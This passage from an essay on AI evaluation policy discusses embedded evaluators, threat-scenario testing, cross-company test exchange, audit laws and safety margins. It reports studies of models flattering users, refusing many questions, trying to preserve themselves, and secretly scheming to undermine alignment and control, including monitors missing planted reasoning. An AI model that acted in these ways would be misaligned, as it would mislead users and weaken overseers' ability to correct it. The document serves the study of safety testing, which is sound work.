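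Embedded evaluators could make errors smaller, because they can see gaps that no outsider could find, but it is less clear that they make errors less alike. METR now works at both companies, so anything it overlooks may go unnoticed at both. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Developers and outsiders also rely on AI models to read records too long for people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that these AI analysts' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If both sides use similar models, they may overlook the same passages.

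A ban on evaluators working at two companies at once was under discussion in October. It would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent anyone from seeing both companies' private tests and noticing a shared gap.

Outside testing is expensive as well. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026 to fund all its work. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing and office space. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

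### Working backwards from a harm

More testers won't help much if they all choose tasks that are easy to grade. A threat scenario gives them a different starting point:

1. Name a harm and who or what could cause it.
2. List everything that would have to happen for the harm to occur, including the safeguards that would have to fail.
3. For each item, decide what evidence would show that the route is blocked.
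4. Build tests for the items on which that evidence is missing, however awkward they are to grade.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is a good example. It considers the harm of a model secretly undermining the methods its developer uses to align and control that model or its successor, and identifies four claims the developer must be able to make with confidence. The table adds an example of evidence against each claim.

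| Claim | Evidence against it | Can a test of the finished model find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | training tasks that a model could pass by deceiving its overseers | no |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | a test run in which the model attempts it | yes |
| No model attempted it during internal use | an attempt in the company's own records | no |
| Monitors would notice the reasoning behind it | a planted example that the monitors miss | no |

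A developer that started from existing benchmarks would probably come up with only the second row, because the other three are about the company's training, records and monitors, which no public suite contains. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies all four rows at OpenAI.

This approach makes the errors in developers' tests smaller if the scenarios are realistic. Developers will still make similar errors unless they choose different scenarios, and their safety frameworks mostly start from the same few dangers. For example, a company that never considered mass persuasion could derive excellent tests for cyberattacks and still have none for persuasion.

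Few developers do this thoroughly. Stelling and colleagues gave the typical framework 16% for identifying risks, which includes modelling how they lead to harm. A framework that combined the best practice found at any company on each point would score 47%. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues note that structured methods of this kind are established in nuclear safety and aircraft control but not yet widely used for AI. These methods mainly require expert time, as the five months that AISI spent on one range suggest.

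### Exchanging tests and incidents

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards external to the models relaxed, and published the results together in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, attempts to get round their safeguards, false statements and scheming.

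Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. All the models from both companies except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one of its tests of false statements, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A company that tested only its own models would find it harder to tell whether they were too cautious or not cautious enough.

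Sycophancy also shows why a second suite is worth having. That April, according to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's tests had missed excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which led the model to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users. The exercise was easy to run because each company could use tests it already had. But it covered only behaviour and oversight, so it couldn't reveal a shared gap in the tests for biology or cyberattacks.

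How much developers learn from exchanging tests depends on how different their suites are. Take the two developers that each test 60 of 100 capabilities. If their suites are independent and each adopts the other's tests, both will cover 84 capabilities and miss 16 instead of 40. If the suites already share 55 capabilities, both will cover 65 and still miss 35. In either case the suites end up identical, so the exchange reduces what the developers miss only once, and they share all the gaps that remain.

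Incident reports avoid this drawback because an incident can expose something that neither suite contained. Anthropic learned of one such omission from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues compare this kind of sharing to the way Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety while competing for sales. California's SB-53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The main risks to a company that reports are embarrassment and legal exposure, which may be why voluntary reports are rare.

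Another drawback of swapping tests is that a test held by several companies is more likely to end up in someone's training data. Keeping test data private makes memorised answers less likely, although it doesn't prevent saturation. A secure testing system could let an outsider run a test without seeing the model's parameters and without letting the developer see the test. The developers could then share the findings and keep their suites different. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have put far less of this infrastructure into practice than is possible.

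### What an audit law would fix in place

Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of auditors are moves towards required audits. Such rules may help close the gaps that developers' tests share, depending on what auditors have to check. A registry alone determines who may audit, not what they test.

An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework would catch broken promises, but it would not reduce the errors in developers' tests or make those errors less alike. A company whose framework omits persuasion could pass every year with a test suite that omits it too.

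A law could instead prescribe the tests, which would probably help the weakest developers most. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Requiring that of everyone would make errors much smaller. But all twelve companies would then share the remaining weaknesses, and the law might keep a test in use for years after models had saturated it.

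The European Code of Practice avoids some of this danger. It calls for up-to-date methods suited to each risk and for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and its examples of methods range from benchmarks to simulations and uplift trials. Developers can meet these requirements in different ways, although they don't have to.

Another possibility is to standardise the conditions of an audit but not its methods. Transluce will describe its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the conditions under which evaluators operate. It will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A law could require every auditor to do the same. Readers could then compare how much each auditor had been able to see, and auditors could still look for different things. Companies promised outside assessment in September 2026, in their own pledges and in an accord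 signed at the White House, but those promises are voluntary.

### Comparable scores or varied tests

Each of these proposals involves a tradeoff between making models easier to compare and testing more tasks. Suppose again that 1,000 tasks are worth testing and five developers each run 50 of them. If all five use the same 50, their scores are fully comparable, but 950 tasks go untested. If they share 20 and each choose 30 others without overlap, together they cover 170.

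Using fewer tasks makes the comparison less precise. The random error in a score is about 1.6 times as large with 20 tasks as with 50 (√(50 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.58). That matters to a customer choosing between two similar models, but much less to a developer that wants to know whether any model can do something dangerous.

Each developer still runs only 50 tasks, so its errors don't shrink unless the others share what they find. If they do, a surprising ability in one model gives developers a reason to test for it in the rest. A small common core of tests with varied additions therefore seems better than using all the same tests or all different ones, but only if developers exchange results promptly. No company has much reason to move first, because its unusual tests will mostly benefit competitors and may make its model look worse.

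### Assuming that the capability is there

When a known gap is too hard to close before a release, a developer can add a safety margin by treating the model as more dangerous than its scores suggest. Stelling and colleagues recommend such margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Several developers did something similar in 2025, adding safeguards because their biology tests could not rule out danger.

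The five-developer example gives a rough idea of a margin's benefits and drawbacks. A harmful model has a true value of −1 and a good one +1, and a developer normally releases a model if it estimates the model's value to be above zero. With a margin of 0.5, the estimate has to be above 0.5.

| Effect of the gap on estimates | Margin | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of releasing a good model |
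|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | none | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| none | none | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

A margin of the right size cancels the gap. If there was no gap, the margin still prevents some harmful releases, but it also raises the share of good models held back from 16% to 31%.

Most models are presumably not harmful, so the margin will hold back more good models than harmful ones. If one model in 20 is harmful and the gap is real, it holds back about 12 good models for each harmful release it prevents. If there is no gap, it holds back about 31. The margin is worth using if a harmful release does hundreds of times more harm than a good release does good, but not if the two are about equal. Less benefit is lost if the developer can release a model with extra safeguards instead of withholding it.

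A safety margin moves all developers' errors towards caution, which makes it the only one of these proposals that works against a shared gap nobody can yet measure. It doesn't improve the measurement or make developers' errors less alike. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes the underlying dilemma that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

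### Capabilities nobody has imagined

Nobody can write a test, a scenario or a targeted safeguard for a danger that no one has thought of. Open-ended work can find some of these dangers before release, because an embedded evaluator or the reader of an open-world evaluation may notice something that no one was looking for. But such work covers few situations, and the people who do it also overlook things.

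Other surprises come to light only when many people use a model. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a study of public posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Discussions of attachment and emotional dependence had risen sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on them. Anyone reading the forum systematically could have raised the alarm then.

A developer can prepare for dangers its tests miss by releasing a model to a small group first, watching for unexpected uses and keeping the ability to restrict it. It can take these precautions without knowing what the danger is, but only while it controls the model. It loses that control when it publishes the parameters for anyone to download.
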